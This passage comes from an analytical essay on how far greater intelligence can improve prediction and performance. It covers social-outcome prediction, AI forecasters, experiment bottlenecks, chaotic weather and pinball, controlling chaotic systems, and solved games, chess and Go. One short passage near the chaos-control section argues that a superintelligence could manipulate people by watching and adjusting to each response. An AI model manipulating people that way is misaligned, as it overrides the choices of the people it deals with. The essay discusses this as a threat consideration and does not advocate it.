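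The teams could see six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. Many teams used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples.

The organizers scored the predictions using R², on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than the error from always guessing the average.

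A simple model did almost as well with four facts, three about the mother when the child was born and one about the same or a similar outcome at age nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best ones were to the actual outcomes. This could mean that the teams had found nearly everything in the data, or that they had all missed the same things.

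To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the most accurate model had predicted. The main interviewer didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades. On a scale from 1 to 4, three of the children (with their names changed) had these results:

| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the data lacked |
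|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term studying in the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbor and several relatives helped to raise her |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out |

Charles moved to the basement after the data ended at age nine, so no survey could have recorded it in time. The same was true of the unexpected death of Bella's father, after which she struggled at school. The researchers could have asked about Lola's neighbor, but they didn't. Hennessey had told them she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, so her situation looked the same as that of many children with milder problems.

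All three kinds of missing information cause irreducible error. The predictions also had learning error, because the teams had only 2,121 families to learn from. Even if each of the 12,942 facts had been a yes or no, the number of possible combinations would have had 3,896 digits. An earlier version of the study, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), explains that data from more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error but could make the patterns harder to learn.

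A mind 100 times more capable than a human could reduce the learning error by using what it knew about how children develop, but it couldn't predict that Bella's father would die. Nobody knows how much of the total error is learning error and how much comes from unpredictable events like this death, because 40 interviews can identify the causes of error but can't measure how much each contributes.

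Trying more models of the usual types doesn't help much. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used data from the same families to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the typical gain over a model that used a single fact was 0.01. Height was much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.62, but a model that used only the child's sex and height at age nine did as well. The researchers didn't test the newest methods, so a better approach might still make more accurate predictions from the same data.

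A better reader can find more in some kinds of evidence. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) tested language models on essays that British children born in 1958 wrote at age 11. The models predicted the children's cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The essays had existed for decades, so this result fits Yudkowsky's argument that people leave a lot of information unused.

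### Are expert forecasters near the ceiling?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people are already close to the ceiling in forecasting world events. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of people equipped with AI tools at this. If they are right, most of the error in the best human forecasts is irreducible.

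This is hard to test directly. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that getting 85 percent of questions right could be excellent or terrible, depending on the questions. Researchers can therefore only compare forecasters with one another. The usual standard is superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments.

Alexander asked an AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It estimated 7 percent, citing 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. A second system estimated 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent. All three could be wrong, even though their agreement is impressive.

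AI systems have quickly caught up with expert forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in summer 2026. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94 percent of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

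Small differences in skill are hard to detect in such contests. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70 percent while another says 60. The first forecaster's average squared error would be 0.21, the best anyone could expect, and the second's would be 0.22. It would take about 340 such questions to show clearly that the first forecaster's lead was more than luck.

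Other comparisons also show AI and human forecasters roughly level, but experts dispute them. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all came from one exercise in 2024. *AIA Forecaster* had reported parity on the same test in 2025, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concluded that such claims hadn't ruled out luck or leakage, where an AI system asked about a past event finds information published after the event.

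These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, but they would also fit if AI systems were about to overtake people. The best evidence for a ceiling comes from how fast AI systems work. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that an AI system can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For a 40-hour week, that is 80 times his speed. With a nearly 100-fold advantage in research speed, AI systems have so far matched the best people but not clearly surpassed them.

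De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, doesn't think the systems are near their limit. A year earlier, he thought they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He thinks some of their remaining faults, such as being unable to read some web pages, should be fairly easy to fix. He expects others, such as overconfidence in their own reasoning, to be harder to fix, but probably not impossible. If he is right, the systems' speed has been making up for poorer judgment, and their forecasts will improve as their judgment does.

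Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer another comparison, because the price of a bet is a joint forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the market price they had been given, not even the superforecasters as a group. We would expect this if prices already reflected nearly all the available information. But Alexander reports that one company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on the market Kalshi in seven months, so at least some prices could have been much more accurate. Some of that profit may have come from reacting to news sooner than other traders, which takes speed more than foresight.

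Prediction must have a ceiling, because some causes of future events haven't happened yet. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that the same situation can lead to several different futures, and that errors in observation make prediction even harder. But this doesn't show that today's experts are near the ceiling. If AI systems become much better at prediction than the professionals over the next few seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about where the ceiling is.

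### Experiments take time

When the existing evidence isn't enough, researchers have to collect more, often through experiments. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed thinking about this in terms of "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If the air force has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much.

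*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five limiting factors that Amodei identified:

- Experiments take time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are inherently complex.
- People may resist a change, or may have to take part in it.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

Amodei expects intelligence to provide ways around most of these limits over time, but not around the laws of physics. He imagined millions of AI researchers, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, a tenfold speedup.

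The economist Tyler Cowen expects a smaller effect on the economy. In a January 2025 interview with Patel, he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. He argued that as intelligence becomes cheaper, other bottlenecks matter more.

Protein design needs both intelligence and experiments. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins using general reasoning and code, with specialized models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11 percent of the designs bound to their target molecules, a remarkable result for a general-purpose model. The rest failed, and researchers had to make and test the proteins to find out which ones worked.

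A higher success rate reduces the number of tests needed. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance of working, a laboratory needs to test 26 designs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At 1 percent it would need 299, and at 50 percent only five. Because the laboratory can test all the designs at the same time, going from 26 to five saves money and materials but doesn't produce a result any sooner.

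Good planning can save even more tests. Suppose one of 1,000 water samples is contaminated, and a test takes a week but works on mixtures. Testing the samples separately could take 999 tests. A scientist can instead use ten, by numbering the samples from 0 to 999 and writing each number in binary with ten digits. The first test is on a mixture of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second is on a mixture of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results, written in order with 1 for contaminated and 0 for clean, are the contaminated sample's number in binary.

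All ten tests can run in the same week. Nine tests cannot guarantee an answer, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations. A mind 100 times more capable than a human could think of this plan sooner, but it would still need ten tests and a week.

The wait is longer when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight one-year trials in sequence. If the thinking went 100 times faster, it would take about a week, but the project would still take about eight years. If better ideas also made half of the trials unnecessary, the project would take about four years. In this example, the better ideas would save twice as much time as the faster thinking.

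Researchers can sometimes replace a slow measurement with a quick one. They can see within weeks whether a drug improves cholesterol levels, while it takes years to see whether it prevents heart attacks. But the quick measurement can mislead them. In 2006 Pfizer stopped a large trial of torcetrapib, a drug that had improved patients' cholesterol, because more patients were dying with it than without it.

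## Predicting chaotic systems

In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, so even very good measurements help for only a short time. A simple example is a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by ten and drops the whole part. Starting from 0.7294…, the rule gives 0.294…, then 0.94…, then 0.4…. Someone who knows only the first four digits knows nothing about the number after four steps, and thinking harder doesn't help, because the later digits can't be worked out from the first four. A measurement 100 times as precise supplies two more digits, which are enough for two more steps.

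### The prediction horizon

The prediction horizon is how far ahead someone can forecast a system before the error grows too large to be useful. For a chaotic system it is roughly

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

where δ₀ is the error in the starting measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. It is often easier to count doublings. The horizon is the time an error takes to double, multiplied by the number of doublings that turn δ₀ into Δ.

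Suppose a forecaster measures temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 5 degrees, and errors double every day. The error can grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings, so the forecast horizon is 5.6 days. With thermometers 100 times as precise, the horizon is 12.3 days. The gain is 6.6 days because a 100-fold increase takes about 6.6 doublings. If errors doubled every day and a half, the gain would be ten days.

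Each further hundredfold reduction in the starting error extends the forecast by only the same amount. If errors double daily, forecasting a year ahead requires a starting error about 10¹¹⁰ times smaller than the tolerable one.

These gains depend on measurement as well as thought. A mind 100 times more capable than a human could design better instruments, choose better places for them and correct faults in the forecasting model. But given the same readings and the same perfect model, it would have the same horizon as anyone else. Precision also improves slowly as readings are added. As with the coin tosses, making the average 100 times as precise takes 10,000 times as many readings.

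### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos rules this out for any mind in our universe. Instruments have finite precision, outside forces interfere, and heat and quantum effects add noise, so there is always some error, which chaos amplifies. The paper concludes that some tasks have a low performance ceiling, however intelligent the mind.

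The main example is the game of pinball in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimeters, and the gap L between disks is 5 centimeters. If the ball arrives a small distance d to one side of its expected path, it hits the curved surface where the angle differs by at least d/R. The reflection doubles that difference, so after crossing the gap, the ball is off course by at least 2L × d/R, which is five times the original error. The next bounce multiplies the error by five again.

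The table shows how many bounces it takes for an error to grow to 2 centimeters, when the ball might miss a disk entirely:

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces |
|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 1.9 |
| 0.01 millimeters | 4.7 |
| 0.0001 millimeters | 7.6 |
| 0.000001 millimeters | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom (0.0000001 millimeters) | 11.9 |

A hundredfold improvement in precision adds fewer than three predictable bounces. Heninger concludes that nobody, including a superintelligence, could predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum theory rules out measuring the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom.

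That limit is too strict for a heavy steel ball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one meter per second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a forecast of about 22 bounces. Heat lowers the limit to about 13, because at room temperature the random motion of molecules makes the ball's speed uncertain enough to shift it by about a tenth of an atom's width between bounces. The exact figure hardly affects the argument, since predicting 22 bounces instead of 12 would require measurements ten million times as precise.

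### Lorenz and the two-week limit

Under the formula, each hundredfold improvement extends the horizon by the same amount, so there is no final limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he considered a fluid with swirls of many sizes, in which errors grow faster in the smaller swirls and then spread to the larger ones.

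Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes a week to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, half a week to spread from small systems to medium-sized ones, a quarter of a week for the step before that, and so on. Observing each smaller scale adds half as much delay as the one before, so the total never exceeds two weeks. In Lorenz's model, forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for individual clouds, a few days for the systems on a weather map and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Reducing the starting error further could not extend these limits.

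*The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) argues that Lorenz used "the butterfly effect" to mean this fixed limit, although most people use it for any sensitivity to small changes.

*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) later estimated what would happen if forecasters measured the large patterns perfectly but missed the small ones. Within about a day, the small-scale errors would cause errors of about one degree and one meter per second in the large patterns. Those errors would then double every three days, as if they had been there from the start. So measuring the large patterns perfectly, rather than with a one-degree error, would extend the forecast by only about a day.

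Detailed simulations also show this rapid early growth. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a conventional physics-based model on a 2.5-kilometer grid, with starting differences a thousandth of the usual size. In 12 hours, the energy of the differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold, doubling every 43 minutes on average. Most of this growth happens in storms and heavy rain. After two days, the growth slowed to one doubling a day.

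Forecasts of day-to-day weather are currently useful for about ten days. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defends an estimate that a nearly perfect model and a tenfold cut in starting error would add at most five days. Under the formula behind that estimate, another tenfold cut would add five more. But in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* (2022), Selz, Riemer and Craig studied 12 real cases with ever smaller starting errors, and estimated that the fast growth of small-scale errors takes over once the starting error falls to about a tenth of today's. If so, starting measurements 100 times as accurate would add well under ten days.

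The two-week figure is uncertain. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces it to a model from the 1960s in which errors doubled every five days. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model is that it uses equations for two-dimensional flow. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large patterns may often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading from the smallest scales. Most modern simulations still put the limit at two to three weeks, but nobody has measured the real atmosphere precisely enough to test it directly.

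### Month-long forecasts made with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For a given date in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what happened, and calculated how to change each number in the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the forecast from two days to 14.

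This worked for all 732 starting times they tried, two for each day of the year. The error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the process to 32 days. These forecasts of the large-scale pattern were useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard and showed some skill for 33. The changes to the starting conditions were about as large as the errors weather services normally make in estimating them.

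The method works out the starting conditions from the later weather, so it can't produce a real forecast. But if small disturbances inevitably scramble the large patterns within two weeks, no starting conditions should give a good forecast for a month. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may affect the large patterns only weakly.

The main objection is that GraphCast may lack the process that sets the limit. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically realistic way. Some showed no rapid early growth of errors. In others, including GraphCast, the growth came from numerical noise, and it disappeared in two of the models when they ran on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that four AI models designed to give a range of possible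 forecasts also did poorly at reproducing this early growth.

This objection isn't decisive, because Vonich and Hakim compared the forecasts with real weather, which does contain small disturbances. If the model ignored something important, its forecasts should have diverged from the observed weather. But the starting conditions contain 10.8 million adjustable numbers, and when the later weather is already known, some of the adjustments may make up for the model's mistakes.

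There are signs that this happened. When the researchers gave the improved starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 percent, while GraphCast's fell by 62 percent. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that adjusting only the starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 79 percent, and adjusting only the model's internal settings reduced it by 76 percent. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the new starting conditions are closer to the truth. In the same paper, Vonich and Hakim say they are now less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

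*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests why AI models forecast so well without a butterfly effect. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn the average influence of those processes without their rapid error growth. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time shows growth more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only two days. The comparison is imperfect because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and so has more chances to go wrong. But the researchers found the same pattern in a simple artificial system, where they could control exactly what data the models received.

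Better choices about what to leave out can therefore improve forecasts without new measurements. They can't extend forecasts beyond the atmosphere's own limit, whatever that is, and the best-supported estimate is still about two weeks for day-to-day weather. A method that found such good starting conditions without knowing what happened next would be stronger evidence against that estimate.

### What remains predictable

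Chaos prevents detailed long-range forecasts but not every forecast. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Lorenz pointed out that slow changes, such as those in sea surface temperature, might also make it possible to predict whether a whole winter will be colder than usual. He added that a prediction that no ice age will begin in the next century is almost surely right.

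Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed. They note that these patterns are harder to find in systems where even the averages change chaotically.

### Steering instead of forecasting

Skilled pinball players do far better than beginners, even though neither can predict a long series of bounces. As Heninger explains, good players catch the ball with a flipper and aim for ramps that score points and return it to them. They avoid the parts of the board where the ball's motion is chaotic.

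A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever happens, and thinks this undermines the case for a useful limit on superintelligence. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos proves too much, because it would apply equally to humans, who routinely carry out plans in a chaotic world. These replies don't remove the limit on predicting a pinball game, but they show that it doesn't limit how well the game can be played.

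A chaotic system can even be controlled without leaving the chaotic region. The multiply-by-ten rule leaves one third unchanged, because 0.3333… becomes 3.3333…, and dropping the 3 gives 0.3333… again. A number that starts 0.0001 away from one third is 0.001 away after one step, 0.01 after two and 0.1 after three. But someone who can measure the number to within 0.0001 after every step and nudge it back by about 0.001 can keep it near one third forever, although their measurements would let them forecast only about four steps.

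The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke proposed a general version of this method in 1990. That year, William Ditto and colleagues used it on a metal ribbon bending chaotically in a magnetic field. They got the ribbon to bend in a regular rhythm by making small changes to the field.

Sensitivity to small changes can also save effort. In the early 1980s, NASA used very little fuel to redirect the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet. Small, well-timed burns and several passes by the Moon were enough, because slight changes to the spacecraft's path had large effects later.

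This kind of control works only if the controller knows how the system responds to a push and can measure and correct an error before it grows too large. The corrections must also be stronger than the random disturbances. Thinking faster helps much more with control than with forecasting. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, long enough for a pinball moving at one meter per second to bounce five times between the disks. In that time, an error of a hundredth of a millimeter would grow to about 3 centimeters. A mind that reacted 100 times faster, with equally fast sensors and magnets, could correct the ball's path before the next bounce.

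The same distinction applies to manipulating people. A manipulator who can watch each response and adjust doesn't need to predict the whole conversation. This weakens Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that chaos in the brain, by making people's responses unpredictable, could make them harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

The weather is much harder to steer. A small push today could change the weather a month from now, but nobody could work out which push would prevent a particular storm. Controlling the weather step by step would mean measuring and correcting disturbances all over the planet, including some that grow within an hour. A tomato grower can instead build a greenhouse and do without next month's forecast, because a thermostat corrects the temperature every few minutes.

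## Tasks where perfect performance is within reach

If a thermostat always keeps a greenhouse at the right temperature, a more intelligent one can't control the temperature any better. This kind of limit is easiest to study in board games, because they have exact rules and clear results. People and programs already play some games perfectly. In others, researchers can measure how much extra computing still improves play.

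### Solved games

In one game, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player facing one or two matches can take them all. A player facing three must leave one or two, so a competent opponent will win. A player facing four or five can win by leaving three, so a player facing six, who must leave four or five, will lose to a competent opponent. A child who knows this pattern will beat a mind 100 times more capable than a human after leaving it six matches.

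Solving a game means finding the result of perfect play by the same backward reasoning. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and drawn otherwise. The starting position in noughts and crosses is a draw. If the first player takes a corner, the second must take the center, because every other reply loses.

Draughts, or checkers, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In 2007, after a project that began in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They worked out the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions, and then searched forward from the start of the game until they reached those positions. Proving that a player can at least draw requires finding only one good reply to each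 of the opponent's moves, so the proof had to examine only about one position in five million.

Yampolskiy points out that once someone has completely solved a problem such as draughts, no further improvement is possible. The best human players were already close to perfect. Marion Tinsley, for decades the world's strongest player, lost fewer than ten serious games between 1950 and his death in 1995. A mind 100 times more capable than a human would probably have drawn nearly every game against him.

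### Chess endgames

Chess programmers solve positions with few pieces left by reasoning backward. They start from every possible checkmate and work out which positions lead to it in one move, then in two, and so on. The resulting tables give the result of perfect play for every position with at most seven pieces, counting the kings. Researchers have also worked out many endings with eight.

People can play far from perfectly even with only four pieces on the board. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a king and queen against a program that defended with a king and rook, using such a table. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne couldn't win within the 50 that the rules allow. After studying the ending he tried again and succeeded on the 50th move.

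Modern programs need the tables much less. *Useful data*, a collection of test results for the leading chess program Stockfish, shows that perfect tables for six-piece endings added about 15 Elo points to versions 6 to 11, but only 2.7 to version 15. Even without the tables, version 15 nearly always got the best available result from these endings.

### The whole game

Nobody has solved chess from the starting position. The game has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. If a proof involved checking only the square root of that number, a computer that checked a billion positions per second would need about 700,000 years, and one 100 times faster would need 7,000. That assumption is optimistic, since the proof for draughts involved checking more than 4,000 times the square root of that game's total number of positions.

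Most experts believe chess is also a draw with perfect play, and the best programs' games fit that view. In one test in *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 and the older Stockfish 14 played each opening twice, swapping colors. From balanced openings, with a minute each per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, 62 percent of the pairs ended in a tie. When Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time, 92 percent did.

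### What 100 times the computing adds

For much of the history of computer chess, programs gained about 200 rating points for each extra ply (one move by one side) they looked ahead, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to consider, so exponential growth in computing power produced steady growth in ratings.

The gains are now shrinking. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small neural network and measured its strength with different amounts of search, by playing it against versions of Stockfish of known strength:

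| Searches per move | Rating | Gain from 100 times the searches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | – |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 658 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 326 |

The first hundredfold increase added about 99 points per doubling, and the second added about 49. With the larger budgets, the program ran up to 16 searches at once, which may explain some of the slowdown because each search had to start without the others' results.

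At higher levels the gain is smaller still. In the Stockfish test, eight times the thinking time improved version 14's results against version 17 by 123 points when the games started at ten seconds, but by only 64 when they started at a minute. The smaller gain is about 21 points per doubling, so 100 times the thinking time would add at most about 140 points if the gains kept falling. In a March 2026 forum post quoted by chrisw (2026), Uri Blass said that doubling the speed of today's top programs adds almost zero points, down from about 70 in the past.

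Part of this decline comes from how ratings work, because a better player has few chances to show it when nearly every game is a draw. When games started from openings that gave one side an early advantage, the same eightfold increase in time, from one minute to eight, added 118 rating points instead of 64.

Another way to measure the gap is by how much thinking time the older version needs to match the newer one. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 in the ten-second games and about 16 times as long in the one-minute games, even though its rating deficit from balanced openings fell from 108 points to 72.

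Better methods have also improved chess programs more than a 100-fold increase in speed would have. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* estimates that Stockfish 13 needs fewer than 100,000 positions per move to play at about Deep Blue's level.

### How high would a perfect player's rating be?

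A chess rating depends on results against other players, so even a perfect player's rating would depend on its opponents. Suppose the best available program lost one game in 100 to a perfect player and drew the rest. The perfect player would score 50.5 percent and lead by only 3.5 rating points. If the program lost one game in ten instead, the lead would be 35 points.

Estimates of this ceiling rely on extrapolation. In *Doubling of time control*, Laskos used games that the program Komodo played against itself to estimate that at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800 on the CCRL list, which ranks chess programs, every game would be a draw and doubling the time would add nothing. This assumes that the trend continues and that Komodo keeps judging positions in the same way. The estimate could also be too low, because two copies of a program share blind spots and may not exploit each other's mistakes.

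An earlier kind of program and a different formula give a much higher ceiling. *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, by Laskos, gives the program Houdini 3 a gain of about 18,100/(log N)² rating points from each doubling of N, the number of positions examined per move. With natural logarithms, the only common choice that gives realistic numbers, a doubling is worth 95 points at a million positions and 53 at 100 million. All the doublings after 100 million add up to about 1,400 points. Houdini 3 already had a rating above 3,000, so this formula would put the ceiling well above 4,000. The formula doesn't account for the growing number of draws, so the lower estimate is more believable for games from the normal starting position.

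If a perfect player's rating were 3,750, Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2,882 could expect about one draw in 75 games and no wins. The comparison is rough because people and programs are rated against different groups of players.

A perfect player wouldn't necessarily be the best at beating weaker opponents. In a drawn position, many moves may keep the draw, and a perfect player who chose among them at random would set fewer traps than a good grandmaster.

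### Winning without a rook

In chess odds games, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. A player missing a rook would almost certainly lose to perfect play, no matter how intelligent. The player's chances depend on the opponent making mistakes, so the results show how large a disadvantage greater skill can overcome against humans.

Volunteers have trained special versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, for these games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a test with slow games and prize money. Most of the games were at rook odds, against players rated between 1,900 and 2,463. Leela played several games at once and at blitz speed, but won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games and lost five.

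The table shows some of the results. Times are for each player, with the seconds added after each move:

| Leela's handicap | Time | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Jerusalem players, average rating 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 |

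The Lenderman result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, also lost to Leela, 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. These scores come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers.

In fast games, a chess engine can give up even more material and still play humans on equal terms. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a challenge in which Leela played without its queen and its opponent played without a knight. With three minutes per player and one second added per move, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, had a winning score, 20–14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which gave people many chances to make mistakes.

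With more time, people make much better use of an extra piece. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin led Leela 4–3 with one game left in a slow match at knight odds, according to a message quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). After the Jerusalem event, Leela's team estimated that in slow chess, a player rated about 2,400 would be an even match for Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds. Winning in Jerusalem with an extra rook still required very accurate play. By Stockfish's assessment, nobody there won a game with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

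These games also give a rough estimate of how much a person would gain from 100 times more thinking time. The team estimated that people play about 600 rating points better in the slow rook-odds games than in the fast ones, compared with a usual estimate of 500. Over 60 moves, each player gets 120 minutes in the slow games and five in the fast ones, a 24-fold difference. Each doubling of time therefore adds 110 to 130 points. If that rate held, 100 times the thinking time would add roughly 700 to 900 points, enough for a strong club player rated 1,900 to play like a grandmaster. The gain would probably be smaller for someone who already had hours to think, as it is for programs.

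### Handicaps in Go

In Go, the weaker player evens the game by placing extra stones on the board before play begins. On a board with 361 places, each extra stone is worth roughly 14 points to strong players. Before programs could beat them, top professionals often guessed that they would need about three extra stones to have an even game against a perfect player.

In January 2018, the Chinese company Tencent's Go program, Fine Art, gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap and still won. In December 2019, the South Korean program HanDol gave the former champion Lee Sedol the same handicap in two games, and each side won one. These results suggest the programs were already close to the strength professionals had expected of a perfect player, but the professionals may have underestimated how strong perfect play would be.

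A program can be far stronger than people and still have serious weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, using a strategy that researchers had found with another program. Handicap games against people can't show how often such a program would lose to a perfect opponent.

### From one game to intelligence in general

The novelist Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, sees chess as a reason to expect a ceiling on intelligence in general. He notes that chess programs surpassed people but that their improvement then slowed near a rating of 3,500, and he thinks intelligence will probably level off too, at "some multiple beyond us".

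The slowdown may reflect little more than the limits of chess. In normal games, a program that never loses has almost nothing left to gain against another strong program. Programs still have room to improve at winning when they start without a rook, and Leela's team expects faster progress there than in standard chess. A more capable mind can likewise move on to other tasks when it reaches the limit on one.

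Chess and Go are also unusually easy to master. The rules never change and both players can see the whole board, so a program can practice against itself millions of times. Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that a program can't practice social skills this way. It can simulate people only as well as it already understands them, and it needs outside data to find its mistakes.

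### Where the best people leave room for improvement

Sotala reviews research on human experts to estimate how much better machines could become. The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in 1992 and found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists did not. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later agreed that an expert's intuition is reliable only if there are stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert gets plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

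Experts who meet both conditions can still be far from perfect, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. He describes a professor who used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms. Less skilled experts named only two of these factors and couldn't simulate the outcome. Three is unlikely to be the best number of causes for every problem, though a mind that could track 300 wouldn't necessarily predict 100 times better.

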